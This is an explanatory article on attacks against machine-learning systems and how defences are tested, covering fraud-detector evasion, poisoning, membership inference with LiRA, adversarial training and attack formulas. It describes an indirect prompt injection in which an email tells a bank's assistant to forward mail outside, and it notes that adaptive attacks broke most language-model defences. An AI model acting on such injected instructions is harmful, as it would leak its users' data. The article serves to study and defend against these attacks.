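# Adversarial and privacy attacks on machine learning as motives for corporate security tools

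## How machine-learning systems are attacked and how defences are measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. The field predates current AI products. By 2004 researchers could get messages past spam filters that had learned from examples, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks. Attackers can also tamper with the data a model learns from, find out whose records were in that data, or copy the model. Over the same years large firms have built tools meant to help defend against these attacks. They have published libraries of ready-made attacks for testing models and set up red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. They have also adopted training methods that protect privacy, and guardrails, which are filters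 or rules that check a model's inputs, outputs or actions.

### A bank's fraud detector

To stop card fraud, a bank can train a model on its past transactions, each labelled genuine or fraudulent. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output matches the labels as closely as possible. Once the model is in use, it computes a confidence score for fraud for each new payment, a step called inference, and the bank stops payments whose score passes a threshold. Real systems add hand-written rules and a few human investigators, who look only at the most suspicious cases.

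An evasion attack alters the input to a finished model without changing the model itself. For example, a fraudster shapes a payment so that its score falls below the threshold, and the altered payment is called an adversarial example. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on a public dataset of 284,807 European card payments from two days in 2013, of which 492 were frauds. Their model, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features turned into a probability), caught 92% of the frauds in the test data before the attack and 56% after it. The altered payments also fooled a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, in 34 of 36 cases, but those 36 had already fooled the first model, which made them a favourable sample for the attack. A card thief could not repeat the experiment, because most features in the dataset are anonymised mixtures of the original ones,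 and the researchers shifted each of them directly by about 2.2 units, which nobody can do at a payment terminal. Some shifts were also large relative to the original value. In the one altered payment shown in full, a feature went from −0.15 to −2.35.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. The attacker plants or changes training records so that the model later misjudges some or all payments. A backdoor is a type of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in the input. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) considers poisoning a poor way to attack a bank, because the training data is generally not online and even a large gang would struggle to inject enough payments to affect the huge daily volume. The paper notes, however, that banks retrain their models as customers'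 habits change, and that the newest data can weigh heavily in the result. An unnoticed fraud may then enter the next training set marked as genuine. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) tested a poisoning attack built for this setting against several detectors on two real bank datasets. The attack worked even with minimal knowledge of the system. The paper's countermeasure cut the stolen money by "up to 100%", a best-case figure that doesn't indicate the typical reduction.

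Other attackers want to learn the bank's secrets rather than change its decisions. Membership inference exploits the fact that models tend to fit their training records better than new ones. Someone who already has a person's transaction record submits it to the model and looks at the score. An unusually confident and correct answer suggests that the record was in the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a version that only compares the model's error on the record with a fixed threshold, and lists it among the most efficient and widely used. At a bank, the attack might reveal only that someone was a customer, but in a study of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

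Training-data extraction aims to recover the content of training records. Strictly, the term applies to generative models, which produce text or images. A person who types the opening of a memorised passage may get the rest of it, including any phone numbers. A bank's fraud detector outputs only a score, so an attacker would have to work backwards from its outputs or parameters to the probable content of a record, which Vassilev and colleagues call data reconstruction. If the bank also trained a chatbot on its customers' letters, extraction in the strict sense would become possible.

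In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs, and using the pairs to build their own model. According to work cited by Vassilev and colleagues, an exact replica isn't possible, but a model that performs about as well is often enough because the copy is usually a step towards another attack. For example, a fraudster with a reasonably good copy of a fraud-detection model could test payments on it and submit only those that pass.

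### An assistant that reads email

Suppose the bank also gives its staff an assistant built on a language model, which generates text, and lets the assistant search their mailboxes and send messages. An employee asks it to summarise the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a line telling the assistant to forward certain emails to an outside address. The model receives the employee's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, with no separate channel for instructions, so it may act on both.

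This attack is called prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. They also describe a message that spreads like a computer worm by making the assistant send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list. They call attacks of this kind indirect prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the assistant. The user is usually the victim in the email case, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and tries to get round the developer's restrictions on the model.

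### Sorting the attacks

The NIST classification separates predictive systems, such as the fraud detector, from generative ones, such as the assistant. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals follow older practice in computer security. An attack on availability stops people using the system, an attack on integrity makes it do something its owner did not intend, and an attack on privacy exposes data or the model itself. For generative systems, NIST adds a fourth goal, misuse, which covers jailbreaks.

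| Attack | Stage | What the attacker needs | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In service | Control over some inputs | Integrity |
| Poisoning | Training | Control over part of the training data | Integrity or availability |
| Membership inference | In service | Permission to query the model | Privacy of people in the data |
| Training-data extraction | In service | Permission to query the model | Privacy of people in the data |
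| Model extraction | In service | Permission to query the model | Confidentiality of the model |
| Prompt injection | In service | Control over something the model will read | Integrity, availability or privacy |

The edition dates from March 2025, and NIST intends to update it as attacks change. In early December 2026, NIST's catalogue listed no newer edition of the report by Vassilev and colleagues. The catalogue entry had two notes, one about a corrected file uploaded in April 2025 and one from June 2025 about an error in the front matter, to be fixed in a future revision.

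### What the attacker knows

Whether any of these attacks endangers a particular firm depends on what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Security engineers write down their assumptions about this in a threat model. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a threat model for card fraud that has little in common with the usual one for image recognition. The fraudster chooses the amount and may know some fixed details of the card, but does not see the features that the bank computes from the card's and the terminal's history. The altered payment need not look innocent to a human, because investigators see so few payments. The fraudster can test the system only by making real payments, may lose a card each time one is refused, and has a limited supply of cards. Feedback can also come late, because an investigator may look at a payment that went through and then block the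 card, as Lunghi and colleagues pointed out in 2023.

Attackers vary most in their knowledge of the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and grey-box covers everything in between. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker receives the model's scores or only its final answer. Scores help a great deal because they show whether a small change to the input brought the attacker closer to the desired result. An attacker who sees only final answers has to search for the point at which a refusal turns into an approval. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A thousand queries are easy to send to an online image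 service, but a card thief would have to attempt a thousand purchases.

White-box attackers are unrealistic for many products, but researchers study them to learn how a system performs in the worst case, and because an old rule in security holds that secrets leak sooner or later. Lunghi and colleagues accept this rule in general but not for card fraud. They argue that a skilled attacker might obtain the parameters of a bank's model once but could hardly do so at scale, and that the parameters keep changing. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Surviving a thorough white-box attack is good evidence that a defence will hold against weaker attackers, but a defence that fails such a test may still protect a bank from the thieves it faces.

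### Testing a defence

Tests of a defence should not rely on its being secret, even if the model's parameters are. They should use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Weaker tests are of little use to a buyer, since a filter built to block a list of known attacks will do well on that list. Vassilev and colleagues recount how one pair of researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and a later team bypassed 13 published defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then tested 12 defences for language models. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

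The researchers in that study deliberately gave the attackers large computing budgets. They argue that nobody should call a defence secure if a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors will defeat it. That is a fair standard for security claims, but it doesn't show how many criminals would make that effort.

Ordinary accuracy, the share of all cases that a model gets right, is a poor guide to how vulnerable a model is to attack or how well a defence works. In the experiment by Fok and colleagues, accuracy was 99% both before and after the attack, while the share of frauds that the model missed rose from 8% to 44%. Only 0.17% of the payments were frauds, so a model that approved every payment would have scored 99.8%. Accuracy can mislead even when the events of interest are not rare, because it is an average over inputs as they normally arrive, and attackers send abnormal ones.

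One measure of a defence is accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each input within a stated limit. The figure can be interpreted only if the limit and the method of attack are known. Unless it is proven, it is only an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the strongest possible attack within that limit, because a better attack could lower it.

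The attack success rate is the share of tries that work, counted either per attempt or per scenario. The per-attempt rate is the chance that a single malicious email succeeds. The per-scenario rate is the share of set tasks, such as getting one particular assistant to leak one particular file, in which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A rate of 1% per attempt becomes 63% over a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of older attacks succeeded in none. The per-attempt rate matters more to the card thief, who loses something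 with each failure, while the per-scenario rate matters more to someone sending emails, which cost almost nothing.

Membership inference attacks are usually reported by their true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, because overall accuracy can hide a loss of privacy. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack correctly identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of people outside it whom the attack wrongly names. Suppose an attack is tested on 10,000 people of each kind. It gives a confident "yes" for 110 of them, is right about 100, and does no better than a coin toss on everyone else. Its overall accuracy is only about 50.2%. But its confident answers have a true-positive rate of 1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and they expose 100 people to an attacker who can be about 91% sure of each. The false-positive rate has to be low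 because most people are not in any given dataset, so even rare mistakes soon outnumber the correct hits. The fraud detector has the same problem. Before any attack, the model that Fok and colleagues trained raised false alarms on under 1% of genuine payments, yet only 17% of its alarms were real frauds.

Even with good measures, results from different papers are hard to compare. Vassilev and colleagues say that reliable benchmarks are lacking and that studies rest on different assumptions. They add that making a model more resistant to attack often reduces its ordinary accuracy.

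### Two questions about the corporate tools

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether these attacks caused large firms to build their security tools and whether the defences work. Experiments can show that an attack or a defence succeeds under stated conditions, but not why a firm built a security tool. Company documents give the reasons a firm chose to make public, along with tests it ran on its own products. Surveys show what people in industry fear and what they say they have installed, as far as their memory and candour allow. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), for example, surveyed 139 practitioners. Incident reports can prove that somebody attacked a real system, but they give no reliable rate because many attacks go unnoticed or undisclosed. Proofs, such as those behind differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one person's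 data can change what a computation outputs), hold against every attacker the theorem covers, including ones nobody has thought of yet, provided that the system in use meets the theorem's assumptions.

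## Laboratory experiments on altered inputs

Most research on evasion attacks uses photographs, but one of the earliest papers dealt with PDF files. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, online 2017) collected 500 malicious PDFs and 500 harmless ones and trained classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers computed a file's score from how often each of about 100 PDF keywords occurred in it, not from what the file did when opened. The attacker's goal was to lower a malicious file's score until it passed as harmless, but the attacker could only add keywords, because removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file.

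The researchers chose keywords using the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature of the input grows. Changing the features that lower the score fastest keeps the number of changes small. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. A linear classifier, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts, missed almost every malicious file after the researchers added 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files.

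Neural networks seemed much harder to fool. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions of the network's score, where the gradient is close to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. When they added a second term to the attack's objective that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, the attack fooled the networks too. Several years later, other researchers mistook the same kind of flatness for a defence.

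### Small changes to photographs

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in networks that recognise images. They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled altered photographs "ostrich" although they looked the same as the originals. The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary digital image.

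The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hard to read still left about half the answers correct, while targeted changes about a sixteenth as large left none correct. Digits altered to fool one classifier also fooled others in 2% to 87% of cases, depending on the pair. This lets attackers prepare an attack on their own model and then use it on one they cannot inspect.

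*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can greatly change a model's output. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of 10,000 features, the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01, and an attacker may change each feature by at most 0.02. If the attacker raises every feature that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by the same amount, all the changes push the score the same way and shift it by 0.02 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 2. In a logistic regression, a shift from −1 to +1 takes the computed probability from 27% to 73%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if every weight has size 0.01, they typically shift the score by only about 0.02.

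The shift in a model's output grows with the number of features, even when the change to each feature stays the same, so inputs with many features, such as images, are especially vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, which left the digits readable to people.

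For a neural network the weights do not give the best direction directly, but the gradient gives an approximation. The *fast gradient sign method* computes the altered image *x*′ in one step:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and θ the network's parameters. The loss *L* measures how wrong the output is, and ∇ₓ *L* is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only whether each gradient entry is positive or negative, so every pixel moves up or down by ε, the largest change allowed. With ε at 0.25, a neural network trained on MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

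Researchers still disagree about why deep networks are vulnerable. Many networks consist of pieces that are each linear, and the linear explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reported experiments in which the two lay on different pieces and the network's output bent more along the direction of the attack than along a random one. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric cause in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). For small colour images of 3,072 numbers each, they estimated that the images an ordinary network confidently assigns to one class, such as cats, vary in about 3,060 dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 20. Nearly any image therefore lies close to one the network would confidently label a cat. Across 18 networks,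 those with lower-dimensional classes resisted attacks better, though this correlation does not show that reducing the dimension would solve the problem. The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues is exact for linear models, and their method works on deep networks whether or not that arithmetic fully explains why the networks are vulnerable.

The 2013 paper on images had three Google employees and one Facebook employee among its authors, and the 2014 paper came entirely from Google. At least two large firms therefore had staff who knew of the problem early. That knowledge was necessary for the attacks to have prompted the firms' security tools, but it is weak evidence that they did.

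### Training a model on attacks

The 2014 paper also contained the first version of adversarial training that took little computation. In adversarial training, the model learns from altered examples as well as ordinary ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each original digit and on its gradient-sign version. This cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 90%.

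These tests used the same weak, one-step attack as the training. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), this attack makes a network's top prediction wrong for about 63% to 69% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with limits on the change to each pixel ranging from 2 to 32 brightness levels. A bigger step does not help much because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes.

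Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against a stronger attack that repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ *L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

In *projected gradient descent*, the step size α is smaller than the overall limit ε, and the clip function brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back to it. If ε is 8 levels and a pixel starts at 100, it stays between 92 and 108 however many steps the attacker takes. On a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

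They wrote adversarial training as a problem with two players:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

*S* is the set of allowed changes, here every pattern δ that moves no pixel by more than ε. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed change to an image that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this loss low on average over images and their labels, and E denotes that average. If the inner maximum is low enough for an image, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it. For a large network, however, the repeated attack only estimates that maximum and may miss a worse change.

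On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the training loop went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within 8 levels of the original.
3. Apply seven gradient-sign steps of 2 levels each, clipping after every step.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce that loss.
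6. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that step 5 also reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and step 3 has found the true maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but rare changes that do more harm could still exist.

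The trained network classified 87.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack in the study. On MNIST the corresponding figures were 98.8% and 89.3%. Small networks trained against the repeated attack sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

### The cost in computing and accuracy

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because each update to the network requires attacking it first. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also need more data. The paper's best model trained on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one, while the CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 photographs.

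Adversarial training with single-step attacks takes much less computation but can collapse without warning. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports one such network that kept 80% accuracy on ordinary images but had zero accuracy under attack. Better one-step methods now exist. One, from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), collapsed in half of its runs without a safeguard and in none of four with it. On a small network, it reached 50.4% accuracy under attack, within 0.1 percentage points of a multi-step method. This removes much of the extra computation for small networks, but the accuracy is still far below that of the largest models.

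Adversarial training also makes a model less accurate on unaltered inputs. It raised the error rate of the network that Mądry and colleagues used from 4.8% to 12.7% on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, under the most common type of pixel limit. Only two of the 184 were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Bunzel used a related design for about half of the models, which makes individual comparisons rough, but the exact matches show losses of a similar size.

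The defence has drawbacks for every user but helps only during an attack. A firm that is rarely attacked could reasonably decide not to use it, even if it works as its inventors describe.

### Defences that failed a second test

Many researchers looked for less demanding defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-tested nine defences from the 2018 edition of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences whose inventors had claimed resistance to white-box attackers, and excluded those with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*. They broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits the inventors had set for the attacker.

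A defence obfuscates gradients when it leaves an attack without a useful gradient to follow, even though adversarial examples still exist. Some of the seven defences passed the image through a step that has no useful gradient. Others transformed the image at random, so that the gradient differed each time, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The PDF classifiers with flat scores had hindered gradient attacks in much the same way, though not by design.

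Athalye and colleagues attacked the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients by estimating the missing gradients, for example by averaging over many random transformations. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of these defences and to 55% for the seventh, which protected a digit classifier. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, close to the figure its inventors had reported.

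The same study lists warning signs that a reviewer can check for without inventing a new attack: a single-step attack beats a repeated one, an attacker with no access to the model beats one with full access, or an attack sometimes fails even when it is free to replace the whole picture. If any of these happens, the attack is probably stuck and the reported accuracy too high.

Almost no new defences came with adaptive tests in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented all 13 of the recent defences they examined from three leading conferences. The usual fault was now in how the inventors had run their tests. Many had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had made the attack maximise a quantity that did not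 reliably track whether the model was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the inventors' own. Most of the defences added no protection. Some, when combined with adversarial training, gave less protection than adversarial training alone.

The team broke all 13 defences it tested, but this is not a failure rate for the whole field, because it chose defences that illustrated different ideas and skipped near-duplicates. It did report every defence it had selected, and the inventors of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked (those of the other did not reply). The three studies, including the one that broke ten detection methods in 2017, wholly or partly broke 30 of 32 defences. A firm that adopted an image defence in those years because of its published score would probably have gained very little protection.

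### Image robustness in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its most competitive category uses CIFAR-10 images and lets the attacks change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July 2026, the top model in this category was 75.28% accurate under attack and 93.6% accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary model reaches 99.5% on unaltered images.

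Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) set the record in *MeanSparse* by adding a filtering step to an adversarially trained model that had scored 73.71%. A later model by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, did almost as well under attack and better on unaltered images.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
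|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network tested by Salvatore and colleagues | 94.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Amini and colleagues, 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The 2017 figure comes from a twenty-step attack and the rest from AutoAttack, so the improvement since 2017 is approximate. Most of the improvement came before mid-2024. The CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's analysis date from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. On ImageNet, Amini and colleagues reached 62.12%, with a limit on pixel changes half as large.

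The top score deserves some caution because the filter that Amini and colleagues added replaces small variations in the network's internal values with their average. This leaves no gradient there, and several of the broken defences had contained similar steps. AutoAttack includes an attack that does not use gradients, which gives some protection against a false result. Still, AutoAttack is automatic, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. If a tailored attack removed the filter's whole benefit, the model's score would presumably fall back to about 73.7%, which would not change the overall findings.

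Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, however much computing a developer used. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. They also misread many of these images, because the attack had sometimes blurred the object beyond recognition or created a convincing picture of something else. Assuming that people would classify all the other test images correctly, the researchers estimated average human accuracy at about 90%. When they excluded the 727 images they judged invalid, the model scored 79% and people scored 96%.

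Three colleagues are a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people. Still, the comparison suggests that the leaderboard makes the gap to human performance look somewhat larger than it is. The same team estimates that closing the gap with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of that period's leading AI chips. More computing will not solve the problem unless training also becomes much more efficient.

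### Stickers on a stop sign

A common objection to this work is that real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to invisible pixel changes. A criminal can crop a picture, cover part of it or use a different one, and often no human will look at the result. Someone who wants to fool a camera also cannot set individual pixels.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to fool an image classifier. They had trained the classifier on American road signs and had full access to it, and they designed the pattern to work from different distances and angles. The classifier mistook the stop sign for another sign of their choosing in all of the photographs from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The stickers were easy to see. The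 researchers also tested the classifier by itself rather than a complete driving system, so the experiment does not show how often a car would have failed to stop.

The main reply to the objection is that small pixel changes are a minimum test. An attacker who can alter an image freely can also make slight changes, so a model that fails against slight changes will also fail against that attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues made the related point that a sensible classifier should not respond to differences too fine for the camera to record. Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for the harder task of making AI systems behave as intended over a vast range of inputs.

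Passing the minimum test proves little, though. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes in a review of past defences that adversarial training against one type of change does not protect a model against another. A model trained against small shifts in brightness may still misclassify an object with a sticker on it.

The reply also assumes that the attacker can make any small change, which is true of someone who uploads a picture but not of the card thief. A system like the fraud detector should at least be tested under the attacker's actual restrictions. Biggio and colleagues ran such a test in 2013, allowing their attacker only to add keywords to a PDF, and the linear classifier failed.

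## Laboratory experiments on leaked data and copied models

An evasion attack changes a model's output without extracting information from the model. Other attackers query a model to learn whose records it was trained on, what those records contained, or what its parameters are. In membership inference, the attacker seeks the least information, only whether a record they already have was in the training data.

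### Inferring membership

The simplest membership inference attack guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. This produces many false positives because some records, such as the stock phrase "please find the invoice attached", get a low loss from any language model, whether or not they were in its training data.

The attacker therefore needs to estimate how the model would have treated the record without training on it. Reza Shokri and three colleagues found a way to do this in 2017, in the experiment that began this line of research. They trained "shadow" models to imitate the target, as Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) recount in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. Because the team knew which records each shadow model had trained on, it could use the models' outputs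 to teach a second classifier to tell members from non-members. The attack needs a lot of computing, as well as data similar to the target's own.

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others turned the comparison into a statistical test for each record, the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. It runs as follows:

1. Gather a pool of data like the target's and draw many random halves from it.
2. Train a reference model on each half, with the target's design and training settings. Any one record has then trained about half of the models.
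3. Compute the record's loss under every reference model. This gives one group of losses from models that trained on the record and another from models that did not.
4. Compute the record's loss under the target, and divide the likelihood of that value in the "trained on it" group by its likelihood in the other.

Suppose that the losses on a record form a bell curve around 1.8 for models trained on it and around 2.0 for models that were not, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 1.82, that value is about 5 times as likely under the first curve as under the second, which suggests that the record was in the target's training data. An easy record has almost the same loss in both groups, so the ratio stays near 1 and the attack does not flag the record.

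### Language models trained on web text

LiRA works best with tens or hundreds of reference models, but training even one large language model is expensive. Attacks that needed less computation often did no better than guessing on language models, so it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked little. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. Their largest experiment used 100 million examples, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000.

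They reported most results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots an attack's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher attack score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like overall accuracy, AUC can be low even when an attack can determine a few people's membership with near certainty.

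For the main test, each model was trained on a single pass through its text. The text contained 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per model parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently.

| Parameters in the model | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
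| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack beat guessing on every model but never reached an AUC of 0.7. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would hardly have helped. Hayes and colleagues had expected model size to make little difference when the training text grew in proportion, and they could not fully explain the uneven results. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million examples, the larger ones leaked more.

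Repeating the training text had a larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. A model with 44 million parameters gave an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its text and 0.744 after two passes over half as much text. For the 140-million-parameter model, ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. Records used late in training were more exposed than early ones, and long records were often more exposed than short ones. The classification of an individual record could still change when the researchers changed the random order of the training data.

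The attacker in this study knows the target model's design and training settings and has the pool of data from which its training set was drawn. Few outsiders know as much about a commercial model, so an AUC of 0.7 is a reasonable upper limit for weaker attacks on models trained this way. Applying that limit to commercial models, which are far larger, is an extrapolation.

Several earlier papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 with much simpler methods. Hayes and colleagues put little trust in these results because the non-members were texts written after the model's training ended, so the attack may have learned to tell old text from new. The same doubt applies to *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026), which assumes full access to the model. Its non-members are questions about later events or questions with false answers, and a model may well react differently to a falsehood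 even if it remembers no training record.

### Models fine-tuned on private data

Many firms fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on their own documents. A bank might fine-tune one on its customers' letters to build a chatbot. Ilić and colleagues at the software company JetBrains attacked models fine-tuned on 10,000 short passages. They used the public base model from before fine-tuning as their only reference model, so the attack required no model training.

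Their attack looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. In training, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 95% gets a push of 0.05, and a token at 2% gets a push of 0.98. Records in the training data receive this push directly, while other records feel it only through their resemblance to training text. The traces of training therefore collect where the model guesses wrong. The attack score for a passage is

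EZ = *P* / *N*

where *P* adds up every rise in the correct token's log-probability between the base model and the fine-tuned one, and *N* adds up every fall, counting only the wrongly predicted positions. A high score marks a likely member.

The table gives the results for models fine-tuned on news articles. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters. LoRA, which needs less computation, leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

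| Model and method | AUC | True-positive rate at 1% false positives | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters), full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion), full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion), full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2, LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

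Hayes and colleagues, using 128 reference models, reached only 0.683 on a model about the size of the smallest of these. Fine-tuning leaks more mainly because the dataset is small, so each record has more influence, and because developers usually train on it several times. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, the attack found 54.1% of members after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the base model is public, the attacker also has an excellent reference model without having to train one.

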